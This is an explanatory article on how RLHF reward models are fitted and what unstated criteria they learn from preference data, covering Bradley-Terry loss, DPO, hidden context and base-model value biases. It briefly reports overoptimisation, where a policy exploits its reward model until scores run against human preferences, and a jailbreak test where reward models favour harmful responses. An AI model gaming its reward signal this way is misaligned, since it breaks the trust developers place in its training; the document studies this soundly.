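# How reward models generalise, and the unstated preferences they learn in RLHF

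## What a reward model is, and three senses of generalisation

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. It suits tasks where nobody can write a rule for a good answer but most people can say which of two answers is better. Researchers first used the method on simulated robots and Atari games, then on text summaries, and it has since become a standard way to turn a model that continues text into an assistant. The method relies on a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. The score stands in for a human judgement, because training needs far more judgements than people could supply.

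The people who supply judgements usually record which answer they preferred, but not why. Fitting a reward model to these records therefore means inferring a criterion that nobody wrote down. The reward model then scores answers to new questions, for new users, and from a language model that is being trained to raise those scores. Whether the scores remain reliable in these cases depends on the criterion the reward model learned.

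### From labels to a trained policy

An annotator reads two responses to the prompt "Why does my phone battery hold less charge than it did two years ago?" and marks one as better. The short response has two sentences: lithium-ion cells wear out with use, and a new battery fixes the problem. The detailed one has six paragraphs on the chemistry of the electrodes, the effects of heat and of charging to full, and how fast capacity usually falls. The prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response together make up a preference pair.

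*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the pipeline that much later work takes as its starting point. The team used it to build InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that follows instructions. They hired about 40 contractors to write example answers to prompts, and fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate those answers, using about 13,000 prompts. For some 33,000 prompts, the contractors then ranked between four and nine responses each. One ranking gives many preference pairs (a ranking of nine contains 36), and the team fitted a reward model to these pairs. In the last step the language model, now called the policy, wrote responses to 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored each response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) made high-scoring responses more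 likely.

To get from pairs to scores one needs an assumption that connects them. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the chance that one response beats another depend only on the difference of their scores:

P(A beats B, given x) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here x is the prompt, r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the reward model so as to minimise the average, over all pairs, of

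loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

Fitting a reward model is thus logistic regression on score differences (Zhao 2026, *From Approximation to Emergence*).

Suppose the reward model gives the detailed battery answer 1.2 and the short one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is 0.69, so the model estimates that annotators choose the detailed answer 69% of the time. If the annotator chooses the detailed answer, the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If the annotator chooses the short one, the loss is −log 0.31, or 1.17, and the correction to the score gap is more than twice as large. A gap of 0.8 is the best possible fit when 69 annotators in 100 choose the detailed answer. The gap therefore reflects how often one answer is chosen, not necessarily how much better it is. It would be the same whether every annotator was unsure or two groups had firm, opposite preferences.

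Now add 5 to both scores. They become 6.2 and 5.4, the difference is still 0.8, and the loss is still 0.37. The same holds for any constant c(x) that depends on the prompt alone, since

( r(x, A) + c(x) ) − ( r(x, B) + c(x) ) = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

The comparisons therefore leave each prompt with its own arbitrary zero point. An answer that scores 1.2 on the battery question is not necessarily better than one that scores 0.9 on a question about bread. Ouyang and colleagues set the overall level by shifting all scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero, a convention that adds no information.

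What remains is to train the policy against the score. Developers rarely maximise the score alone. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with:

maximise: average of r(x, y) − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

In this objective, π is the policy being trained, π₀ is the reference policy (usually the fine-tuned model from the first step), and y is a response that π produces. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far π has moved from π₀ as the average of log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) over π's responses. The coefficient β sets how much reward is subtracted per unit of divergence. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) gives two reasons for this penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps the policy's responses close to those on which the reward model was trained.

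The objective has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. To derive the solution, we fix a prompt and set the derivative of the objective with respect to each response's probability to zero, subject to the probabilities summing to one. This gives log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) = r(x, y)/β plus a constant that is the same for every response, and exponentiating both sides gives the formula. A constant added to all scores for one prompt also cancels here, because it multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor.

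The battery example shows what β does. Suppose the reference policy produces only the two answers, with equal probability. The trained policy then gives the detailed answer 52% of the time with β = 10, 69% with β = 1, and 99.97% with β = 0.1. With β = 0.1, the policy almost never gives the short answer, even though nearly a third of the annotators behind the 0.8 gap preferred it. With a real language model, nobody can sum over every possible response, so PPO only approximates the exact solution, but the direction of the effect is the same.

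### Three kinds of reward model

Different kinds of model can compute r. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) sorts current reward models into three types.

A scalar reward model is a language model whose last layer, which predicts the next word, is replaced by a layer that outputs a single number. It is trained with the loss above. InstructGPT used this type of reward model.

The DPO-implied reward comes from reading the exact solution backwards. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved it for the reward:

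r(x, y) = β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it drops out of every comparison. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) can therefore put the first term into the Bradley-Terry loss and train the policy on preference pairs, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. The resulting policy still contains a reward, which can be computed from its log-probabilities. If β is 0.1, and training has raised the log-probability of the detailed battery answer by 5 and lowered that of the short one by 3, the implied rewards are 0.5 and −0.3. The gap is again 0.8, which gives the same predicted win rate of 0.69.

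A generative reward model is a language model that a developer prompts to compare or grade responses, often with some reasoning first. The developer then extracts a score or a ranking from the text. Some versions instead use the probability that the model assigns to a particular word, such as "yes".

Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the DPO form can express any reward the Bradley-Terry model can distinguish. But *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) compared scalar and DPO-implied rewards on models of 2 to 7 billion parameters and found the implied reward consistently worse on new data. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) also accepts that the two differ in accuracy, and looks for the cause in how each type computes its score. So two reward models can share data and a loss function, be able to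 represent the same rankings, and still learn different ones.

### One question, two applications

Which of the two battery answers is better depends on the product the reward model is used for. The short answer is better for a phone company's customer-service bot, whose users want to know what to do and get on with their day. The detailed answer is better for a research assistant, whose users want the mechanism and the evidence. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses these two applications to argue that a reward model should score the same prompt and responses quite differently in each setting.

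A score that depends only on the prompt and the response cannot do so. The prompt and the two answers are the same for both products, so r(x, short) and r(x, detailed) are also the same. Both products therefore get the same ranking, which is wrong for one of them. More data of the same kind or a bigger model will not help, because the inputs don't include the fact that determines which answer is better.

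It is also easy to miss in the data. If the annotators had the research assistant in mind, they would choose the detailed answer, but they would give the same label if they simply liked long answers or thought the short one curt. *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from Lambert's course on RLHF, lists what a single score has to combine: helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, along with the annotator's culture and the interface. An unstated criterion is a standard that shaped the labels but appears nowhere in what the reward model receives, such as "write for someone doing research" in this example.

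A developer who needs different rankings for different products can collect new comparisons and train a reward model for each product, which is expensive. Yu and colleagues instead add a third input, a principle stated in words, so that the score becomes S(principle, prompt, response). The developer can also describe the application in the prompt. The prompt x then differs between the two cases, so the argument that the rankings must agree no longer applies.

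Zhou and Li tested how well the last of these works. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses that differed in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. A model then wrote a prompt for each response, designed to make that response the right choice. In one task, a terse, formal answer fits a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and a chatty answer fits a request for an explanation at a safety workshop for teenagers. The best of 24 reward models picked the right response from a pair 69.97% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The best score for picking from all four was 49.27%, where guessing gives 25%. The two DPO-implied rewards tested scored only about 55% on pairs.

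Putting the criterion in the prompt makes the right ranking possible, but current reward models often fail to produce it. Flaws in the benchmark may explain some of these failures. Language models wrote both the prompts and the responses, and people checked only a fifth of the tasks, so the "right" choice may be debatable on some items. It seems unlikely that this explains all the failures.

### Three senses of generalisation

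A claim that a reward model generalises could refer to new samples of the same kind, the responses of an optimised policy, or a different criterion. In practice, a model can generalise in one of these senses but not in another.

**New samples of the same kind.** The standard test sets aside some preference pairs and counts how often the reward model scores the chosen response higher. Ouyang and colleagues ran a slightly harder test by splitting their annotators into five groups, training on four and testing on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the annotators left out, against 72.4% on those whose labels were used in training. Annotators agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, so there was little room for improvement. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of news articles. Their larger model agreed with annotators on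 66.5% of comparisons, almost as often as annotators agreed with one another (66.9%). This is a stronger result than a plain held-out score. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) points out that a held-out set from the source data shows only whether the model has learned that source, and that a test on another domain is needed to show whether the learned signal still holds when the prompts, response style or dataset quirks change.

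Even so, a good score of this sort is weak evidence of which criterion the model has learned. Stiennon and colleagues had annotators make small edits that improved summaries. Their larger reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% for a separate group of human judges. When the edits also shortened the summary, the rates fell to 62.6% for the model and 76.4% for people. Length had become part of the model's criterion, but this barely showed in its overall accuracy.

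**The responses of an optimised policy.** Most of the comparisons behind InstructGPT involved responses from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning then changes the policy, so its responses come from a different distribution than the ones annotators compared. Zhao defines the gap as the difference between how well the reward model predicts preferences on the training responses and on the optimised policy's responses. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) derives a bound in which the error from this shift depends on the reward model's training error and a coefficient for how well the training data cover the policy's output. More preference data can reduce the training error, but improving coverage requires comparisons closer to what the policy now writes.

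A reward model can do well on new samples and still fail when a policy is optimised against it. When Stiennon and colleagues optimised policies harder and harder against an earlier version of their reward model, the summaries improved at first and then got worse, until the model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. This is called overoptimisation. The reward model that did well on news articles was a later version, built in the same way by the same team, so these results don't quite show a single model passing one test and failing the other. Even so, held-out accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

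A reward model for the research assistant could rank every possible response exactly as a researcher would, including any response an optimised policy might produce. It would then generalise perfectly to new samples and to the policy's responses, but it would still be wrong about the battery question for the customer-service bot, because responses there are judged by a different criterion.

Criteria also shift within a single project. Ouyang and colleagues prioritised helpfulness in the training labels, then asked annotators to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The policy still did well, and people preferred the largest InstructGPT model's output to GPT-3's 85% of the time. So a change of criterion need not do serious harm, presumably because the two standards agree on most prompts. Where they disagree, the results can be much worse. Yu and colleagues ran several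 reward models on RM-Bench, which applies one fixed notion of the better answer, and on their own RABench, where the correct ranking depends on a principle stated for each item. A scalar model called Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 scored 72.6% on RM-Bench and 63.0% on RABench. Another, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, scored 71.7% and 71.4%. Skywork's drop can't all be attributed to the change of criterion, because the two benchmarks contain different items. But both models faced the same items on each benchmark, so it is harder to explain in this way why Skywork was 0.9 points ahead on RM-Bench and 8.4 points behind on RABench. A developer who chose between them by RM-Bench score would have picked the model that does worse when the criterion varies.

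## Collecting comparisons, and what the labels leave out

### From the annotation guide to the dataset

A team that pays for preference data usually begins by writing down what it wants. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's book on RLHF, describes detailed documents with priorities and corner cases, which the buyer and the data vendor agree on before labelling starts. Annotators read the document, compare responses and record their choices. The team then trains the reward model on the choices alone.

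The annotator instructions for HH-RLHF, a public dataset that Anthropic collected to train a helpful and harmless assistant, give an idea of what such a document contains. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) adapted them so that a language model could follow them. In this version, a helpful response is one that a friend or a subject expert might give. A user with a painful personal problem may need empathy, while a user with a practical question wants a concise answer. Annotators should check facts and never reward invented ones. They should also welcome some humility in a response, but not idle chatter.

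Under these instructions, the short battery answer should win because the question is practical, but an annotator who read only that answer would leave the same label. Anthropic's interface let annotators mark the strength of a preference on an eight-point scale and add notes, but training used only which side of the scale they marked. A label in favour of the short answer also doesn't imply that the answer is good. As Lambert notes, a chosen response need only be better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

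The pooled labels reflect some of the guide, but more crudely. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) estimated how much features of a response change its chance of winning, holding length constant. In HH-RLHF, responses that express uncertainty or deflect the question win 14 percentage points less often, and responses that give direct advice where the alternative asks a clarifying question win 7 points more often. Annotators may have been marking down chatter and evasion, as the guide intended. But the labels fit "never sound unsure" about as well as "be humble without padding", and a reward model may learn the simpler rule. Movva and colleagues flag this risk and cite earlier work in which training on HH-RLHF made models more overconfident.

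### Hidden context

The reason for a choice, the strength of the preference, the annotator's identity and the instruction in force can all affect a label without reaching the reward model. Siththaranjan and colleagues call such information hidden context. In their definition, a response a has utility u(a, z), where z stands for everything hidden. Each comparison has its own z, which follows some distribution. The chance that a beats b in the data is then

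p(a, b) = average over z of O(a, b, z)

where O is 1 if u(a, z) > u(b, z), ½ if the two utilities are equal, and 0 otherwise. Once z is fixed, so is the choice, apart from ties. All the apparent randomness in the labels comes from the fact that z varies and nobody recorded it.

The definition is deliberately broad, so z can be the annotator, the day of the week, the objective (helpful or harmless), or a random error in judgement. Random errors should be handled quite differently from real disagreements, but a scalar reward model gives each response a single score in every case. It therefore has to average over z, in a way determined by the Bradley-Terry loss.

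### A Bradley-Terry fit ranks by Borda count

The Borda count is a voting rule. Voters rank the candidates, and a candidate earns a point from a voter for each rival ranked below it. For responses, the equivalent is the average chance of beating the others:

BC(a) = average of p(a, b) over all other responses b

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses in exactly this order: r(a) > r(b) if and only if BC(a) > BC(b). They assume unlimited data, pairs sampled uniformly, and a score that can take any value for any response. (Their definition also counts a response's comparison with itself as ½, which leaves the order unchanged.)

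The proof is short. At the minimum of the loss its derivative with respect to each score is zero, which gives, for every response a,

sum over b ≠ a of σ( r(a) − r(b) ) = sum over b ≠ a of p(a, b)

If response a is compared once with each other response, the left side is the number of wins the model predicts for it, and the right side is the number it actually gets. Adding ½ to both sides, for the comparison of a with itself, turns the left side into S(r(a)), where S(t) is the sum of σ( t − r(b) ) over all responses b. S is the same function for every response, and it increases with t, so the response with more wins must have the higher score. The usual regularisation term, which penalises large scores, adds another increasing term, so the argument still holds.

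In one example, 60% of annotators rank three responses to the same prompt in the order a, b, c, and the other 40% rank them b, c, a. Every pair comes up equally often. The Borda counts are 0.6 for a, 0.7 for b and 0.2 for c. With a's score fixed at zero, the unregularised fit gives b a score of 0.31 and c −1.24.

| Comparison | Annotators who choose the first response | Probability under the fit |
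|---|---|---|
| a against b | 60% | 42% |
| a against c | 60% | 78% |
| b against c | 100% | 82% |

The reward model ranks b above a, although 60% of the annotators prefer a to both b and c. It does so because every annotator prefers b to c, whereas 40% rank a last. One can defend b as a compromise, since no annotator ranks it last, but the developer never decided to favour compromises and would not see from the scores that the reward model had done so.

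If we remove c, the fit for the remaining pair is r(a) − r(b) = ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, so a now scores higher than b, although no annotator has changed their mind. The order of a and b depended on whether annotators also saw c, which might have been a weak response from an older model.

The fitted scores also depend on how often annotators compare each pair. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that minimising the Bradley-Terry loss minimises the average divergence between actual and fitted preference probabilities, with each pair weighted by its frequency in the data. In the example, a and b get equal scores if annotators compare them exactly twice as often as each of the other pairs, and a scores higher if annotators compare them more often than that. The weights matter here only because no set of scores reproduces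 all three percentages exactly. Such scores would have to put a above b, b infinitely far above c, and a only slightly above c.

Real data meet the theorem's assumptions only loosely. HH-RLHF has two responses per conversation, so a reward model can't average over a full set of alternatives and has to average across similar prompts instead. This makes the ranking a tendency rather than an exact result. Siththaranjan and colleagues checked the tendency on synthetic data, with responses placed on a line from 0 to 1. Up to 0.8, a response's utility equals its position. Above 0.8, its utility is either twice its position or zero, with equal probability. Mean utility rises steadily throughout, but the Borda count drops at 0.8, and the learned scores followed the Borda count.

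### Strong minorities and weak majorities

Borda counting also discards the strength of a preference. The main example in *Distributional Preference Learning* is a college-admissions assistant whose developer asks users which answers they prefer. Some answers mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from high-income families and would rather read about something else.

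Suppose that 80% of users get a utility of 1 from the answer without the grant and 0 from the answer with it. The other 20% get 0 from the answer without it and 10 from the answer with it. The labels favour the first answer by 80 to 20, so the fit puts it ahead by ln 4 = 1.39. Mean utility gives the opposite order:

- without the grant: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8
- with the grant: 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.0

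As in the battery example, training a policy with a small β exaggerates the gap. If the reference policy gives the two answers equally often, the odds against mentioning the grant become about a million to one at β = 0.1.

Collecting more labels would not help, because every label would be the same if the minority's 10 were 2 or 1,000, and the mean favours the grant only when that number is above 4. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no algorithm that receives only comparisons can always recover the order of mean utilities. For example, suppose response a is worth 0 to everyone. If response b is worth 3 to half the annotators and −1 to the rest, its mean is 1. If b is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, its mean is −1. Annotators split evenly between a and b in both cases, so any method that receives only their comparisons must give the same answer in both and will be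 wrong in one of them.

They also show that the fit averages percentiles instead of utilities. For each value of z, it ranks a response's utility as a percentile among all the responses. A person's top choice therefore gets the same credit whether they narrowly prefer it or badly need it. This hurts the low-income student, but it also limits the influence of a small group with extreme demands, and the same paper warns that catering to such a group could be dangerous.

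The fitted scores do rank responses by mean utility under some conditions on the deviation ε(a) = u(a, z) − ū(a), the difference between a response's utility in a given context and its mean utility ū(a). It is enough that the deviations are independent across responses and have the same distribution, and that the difference between two of them has some probability of lying arbitrarily close to zero on either side. Normally distributed errors qualify, so a crowd of careful but fallible annotators with the same standard causes little trouble. The Pell Grant case violates two of these conditions. Utility varies far more for the answer with the grant than for the one without, and the two deviations are linked because the users who gain from one answer lose from the other. The ranking can also be wrong when the majority prefers the response with the higher mean in every pair. The paper constructs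 three responses for which this happens, and the fit puts the best one second.

Annotators can also exploit the rule by misreporting their preferences. In the three-response example, b wins even though 60% of annotators like a best. Some of that 60% could falsely report the ranking a, c, b, so that b loses comparisons with c and its Borda count falls. If more than a third of them do this, a wins. The other 40% can't respond by lowering a's count, because they already rank a last. Siththaranjan and colleagues took the general result from voting theory and did not test whether annotators behave this way. Contractors may not care which response wins, and they would need to know roughly how others vote. Users have more reason to misreport when they are training an assistant that they will go on using.

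Replacing Borda count with another rule doesn't automatically remove the incentive to misreport. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives examples in which an annotator gains by misreporting under two other methods for aggregating several annotators' preferences, Pessimistic Social Welfare and MaxMin-RLHF. MaxMin-RLHF chooses the policy that maximises the utility of the worst-off annotator. In the MaxMin-RLHF example, an annotator who answers truthfully gets a utility of 1/2, but can get 3/4 by misreporting so as to appear to be the one who would lose most.

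### Choices when collecting the data

Ratings are the obvious way to capture strength of preference. If annotators give each response a number and the developer fits a score by least squares, the best score for a response is its mean rating, whatever the hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues use this score as their benchmark, but it assumes that a rating is a utility on a scale that all annotators share, with no upper limit. Suppose the Pell Grant users rate answers from 1 to 5, and 80% of them are high-income. High-income users give 4 to the answer without the grant and 3 to the answer with it, while low-income users give 1 and 5. Both answers average 3.4. Low-income users have already used the whole scale, so they can't express a stronger preference that would put the answer with the grant ahead.

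People also find it hard to rate consistently, which Pukdee and colleagues give as the usual reason for preferring comparisons. Lambert reports that common practice is to train on rankings and keep any ratings as metadata. Some teams collect ratings and then turn them into pairs. UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, pairs the highest-rated response to a prompt with a random lower-rated one, which discards the size of the gap. A graded comparison seems a better compromise. Annotators still make the easy judgement, they can mark a tie if the scale has a midpoint, and the grade remains available even if the first reward model uses only which response was preferred. Besides ratings and comparisons, *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) uses demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and preferences between descriptions.

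Keeping an anonymous identifier for each annotator adds only one column to a dataset. Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about values, has such identifiers, and Movva and colleagues used them to study how annotators' preferences differ. Annotators differed most, by a clear margin, on whether they preferred prose paragraphs to bulleted lists. Paragraphs were the least popular feature overall, yet an estimated 18% of annotators prefer them. Without identifiers, these people's votes would look like errors in a general preference for lists. The team used the identifiers to fit a separate weight for each annotator on this one feature, which slightly improved prediction of that annotator's other choices, by at most 1.1 points on a measure where guessing scores 50.

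Asking annotators for reasons takes more of their time. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* describes a method that asks people which example is better and which features mattered, and also draws conclusions from what they leave out. In its mushroom-picking task, someone who says they prefer a mushroom for its colour and shape probably doesn't care about its weight. Movva and colleagues compared 5,000 written explanations from Community Alignment with the features on which the two responses differed. A language model judged that 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of the four active features, against 33.3% for four features chosen at random from the inactive ones. The explanations carry information, but many were brief or vague, and people are often poor at describing why they chose something, so stated reasons are better used to check the criterion inferred from choices than to replace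 it.

If annotators judge responses by more than one objective, the dataset should record which one applied to each comparison. In HH-RLHF, annotators compared some responses for helpfulness and honesty, and others for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each kind of comparison and on both together, then tested them on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model into harmful output.

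| Labels used for training | Harmful response scored higher | Agreement with helpfulness labels |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmless only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both together | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model judges helpfulness nearly as well as the model trained only on helpfulness, but it scores the harmful response higher in a quarter of the jailbreaks. The experiment probably overstates the problem for the original dataset, because most prompts in the harmlessness part of that dataset are attempts to elicit bad behaviour, so a reward model can infer the objective from the prompt. The researchers removed this clue by having GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite objective. GPT-3.5 also added noise, since it agreed with the human labels only 63% of the time when it used the same objective. Still, jailbreaks disguise harmful requests, so inferring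 the objective from the prompt is likely to fail on them. A developer who knows the objective behind each label can train two reward models and decide explicitly how to combine them. When nobody recorded the objective, distributional preference learning, which predicts a spread of scores for each response, can detect some of these conflicts.

The choice of responses to compare also limits what the labels can reveal. However many annotators there are, they cannot express a preference about a criterion if the responses never differ on it. Annotators for Community Alignment and for PRISM, another dataset of conversations about values, received the same instruction for starting conversations. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models and differ mainly in style, tone and whether they engage with the question at all. For Community Alignment, one model wrote four responses with diverse values,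 and these differ more in content, such as practical steps versus advice on mindset.

Few teams publish enough for outsiders to reconstruct any of this. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. The largest recent releases are NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference, which adds preferences to ratings, and HelpSteer3-Preference. Useful documentation would include the guide, the objective for each comparison, the source of the responses, the original scale and dates. Dates matter because instructions can change during collection. Lambert describes contracts in which data arrive in weekly batches over about six weeks, and the early weeks are used to narrow the goals and methods. Two batches of one dataset may therefore follow different instructions, with only the batch number to indicate the change.

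### Reading a dataset's unstated criteria

Most developers inherit some preference data whose labelling guide they have never seen. They can still look for the data's unstated criteria before training a model. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) does this by reversing constitutional AI, a method in which a language model judges responses by a written list of principles. It starts from the judgements and looks for a short list of principles that reproduces them.

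A language model receives a labelled pair and proposes principles that would explain the label, such as "select the more polite output". The algorithm groups similar proposals and keeps one from each group. A language model then applies each principle to many pairs, voting for one of the two responses or marking the principle as not relevant. The algorithm drops principles that don't help predict the labels or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs, and ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones. The top few form the constitution. The researchers test it by counting how many of the original labels a language model reproduces when given the constitution.

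Findeis and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this test. Language models already share many of the preferences of typical annotators, so they predict ordinary labels well without a constitution. On AlpacaEval, a set of 648 comparisons, adding one made almost no difference. Findeis and colleagues therefore flipped every label and generated new constitutions. A model given one of these reproduced 66% of the flipped labels on unseen pairs, compared with 27% for a model without one, so the constitutions did carry information from the data. The older GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same constitutions.

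Movva and colleagues analyse how responses differ before they use the preference labels. They convert each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one response's embedding from the other's. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to rebuild these differences from 32 features, of which about four are active for any pair. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes how the responses differ. Finally, a logistic regression estimates whether each feature predicts the label when length is held constant. Because only this last step needs labels, a team can run the earlier steps before paying annotators, to check whether its responses differ in the ways it wants to ask about.

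Annotators' choices in widely used datasets follow some criteria that few developers would write into a guide. On LMArena, a public site where visitors vote between two models' responses, refusing a request lowers a response's win rate by 31 points, and headings, lists and bold type raise it by 19. Movva and colleagues read examples and confirmed that many of these refusals were correct and that voters had chosen the unsafe alternative. In HH-RLHF, by contrast, responses that go along with violent or illegal requests lose 14 points. Jokes help on Reddit and LMArena but hurt in HH-RLHF. Many developers merge such datasets, which creates hidden context because the source of a comparison affects its label. Findeis and colleagues found a milder example in PRISM and an earlier release of the LMArena data, in which annotators chose the "overly lengthy" response about 57% of the time when that principle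 applied.

A description like this can guide a repair. Movva and colleagues flipped the labels of the 1,000 LMArena pairs on which the refusal feature was strongest and retrained a reward model. Its accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2, where guessing scores 25%, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no measurable loss elsewhere. This is better evidence that the feature picked out pairs that matter than a plausible description would be, and it is good evidence in its own right.

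The descriptions are incomplete, however. A model using only the sparse features scored 0.672 on average at predicting labels, where guessing scores 0.5, while a reward model fine-tuned on the same data scored 0.766. So the features miss about a third of the reward model's improvement over guessing. The verbal descriptions lose more information. Their average correlation with the features they describe was 0.33, although the team discarded those with no significant correlation before the main analysis. The team also removed questions with objectively correct answers, because embeddings are unlikely to register whether a response is right. The method therefore can't show how far annotators rewarded correctness. Inverse constitutional AI has no such restriction, but it found fewer useful criteria in a comparison by Movva and colleagues. Across five datasets, 28 of its top 50 features significantly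 predicted the labels, compared with 43 of 50 for the sparse features.

Even a list of accurate principles doesn't settle what happens when two of them conflict. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) held the list fixed and changed only how they applied it. A language model that read the whole list agreed with a simple majority vote among the principles on 73% of pairs. Different language models applying the same principle also agreed on 73% of votes, while one model repeating the task agreed with itself on about 81%. Rewriting vague principles raised agreement between the whole-list reading and the majority vote to 78%. Two readers can therefore accept the same description of a dataset and expect different labels from it. Learned weights can settle how to combine the principles, but readers can still interpret each one differently.

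These methods also do not identify the annotators' reasons. Findeis and colleagues stress that their principles only correlate with the labels and that several constitutions may fit equally well. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasise environmental sustainability win 34 points less often. The annotators were probably rejecting irrelevant digressions, since Movva and colleagues read the pairs and found that sustainability had mostly come up in response to unrelated prompts. Hostility to environmentalism seems less likely because 75% of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on these pairs could still learn to penalise sustainability itself, including in answers to users who ask about it. To separate the two explanations, a developer needs comparisons in which the topic is relevant and only one response addresses it.

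## Choosing a base model and training the reward model

### Many scores fit the same comparisons

A dislike of sustainability and a dislike of digressions explain the labels in Community Alignment about equally well. Every preference dataset leaves some ambiguity like this, because the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the score gaps between responses that annotators compared. Two reward models with the same gaps on those pairs have the same loss, even if they score other responses differently. Something other than the labels must therefore determine which model training produces.

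Reward models that fit the training data equally well can rank new responses differently. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of two features of a response, its length and whether it explains a mechanism. In every training pair, the chosen response is one unit longer than the rejected one, and only the chosen response explains the mechanism. Weights of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½) all score the chosen response 1 higher, so they give the same loss. Now take a new pair in which one response is again one unit longer, but only the shorter one explains the mechanism. The first set of weights scores the longer response 1 higher, the second scores it 1 lower, and the third gives a tie.

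Which of these gradient descent reaches depends on how the model scales its features. Each step changes the weights by a multiple of a feature difference from the training data, so weights that start at zero stay proportional to (1, 1), and the two responses in the new pair get equal rewards. If the model instead represents length on a scale twice as large, the training differences become (2, 1), and the weights end up proportional to (2, 1). The new pair's difference becomes (2, −1), so its reward gap is proportional to 2·2 − 1·1 = 3, and the longer response wins even though the labels are the same.

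In a real reward model, the features are a language model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes while predicting the next word. They come from the base model, which is the language model that training starts from. The result of training also depends on accidental regularities in the dataset and on how the reward model turns hidden states into a score.

### Values inherited from the base model

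Developers usually build a reward model from a language model that someone else has trained. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) investigated which values the reward model inherits from that language model. They used exhaustive token search, in which the reward model scores every token in its vocabulary (each a word or part of a word) as the answer to a prompt such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The search is therefore certain to find the one-token answers that the reward model scores highest and lowest.

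Some of the same researchers introduced the search in 2025, when they compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The one based on Gemma, Google's family of open models, gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", while the one based on Meta's Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest. Across ten reward models, the choice of base model accounted for 27% of the variance in how differently they ranked tokens.

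The 2026 study measured this difference on ten reward models near the top of the RewardBench leaderboard, four based on Gemma and six on Llama. It used 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst, in varied wordings. Scoring each token takes a separate pass through the reward model, so for these prompts the team scored only nouns from dictionaries that psychologists had compiled and validated. One dictionary covers agency, the pursuit of individual goals ("success", "skills"), and communion, the forming of relationships ("love", "friends").

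On prompts for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On prompts for the worst thing, both differences reversed. The effects were medium-sized, with Cohen's d (the difference between two groups in units of the spread within them) between 0.40 and 0.43. The reversal matters because a model that gave certain words high scores regardless of meaning would rank them high on both kinds of prompt. Words for authority, loyalty and sanctity, from a second dictionary, did show this pattern, so the differences on those words are weaker evidence of a difference in values.

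Llama-based reward models lean towards agency only in comparison with Gemma-based ones. Their ten highest-scoring tokens still included more communion words than agency words, with averages of 3.67 and 2.33. The Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words.

Christian and colleagues then tested Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B before any reward training, recording the log-probability that each model assigns to each dictionary noun as an answer. The instruction-tuned versions differed from each other in the same way as the reward models, and so did the pretrained versions they were built from. The difference was therefore present before reward-model training.

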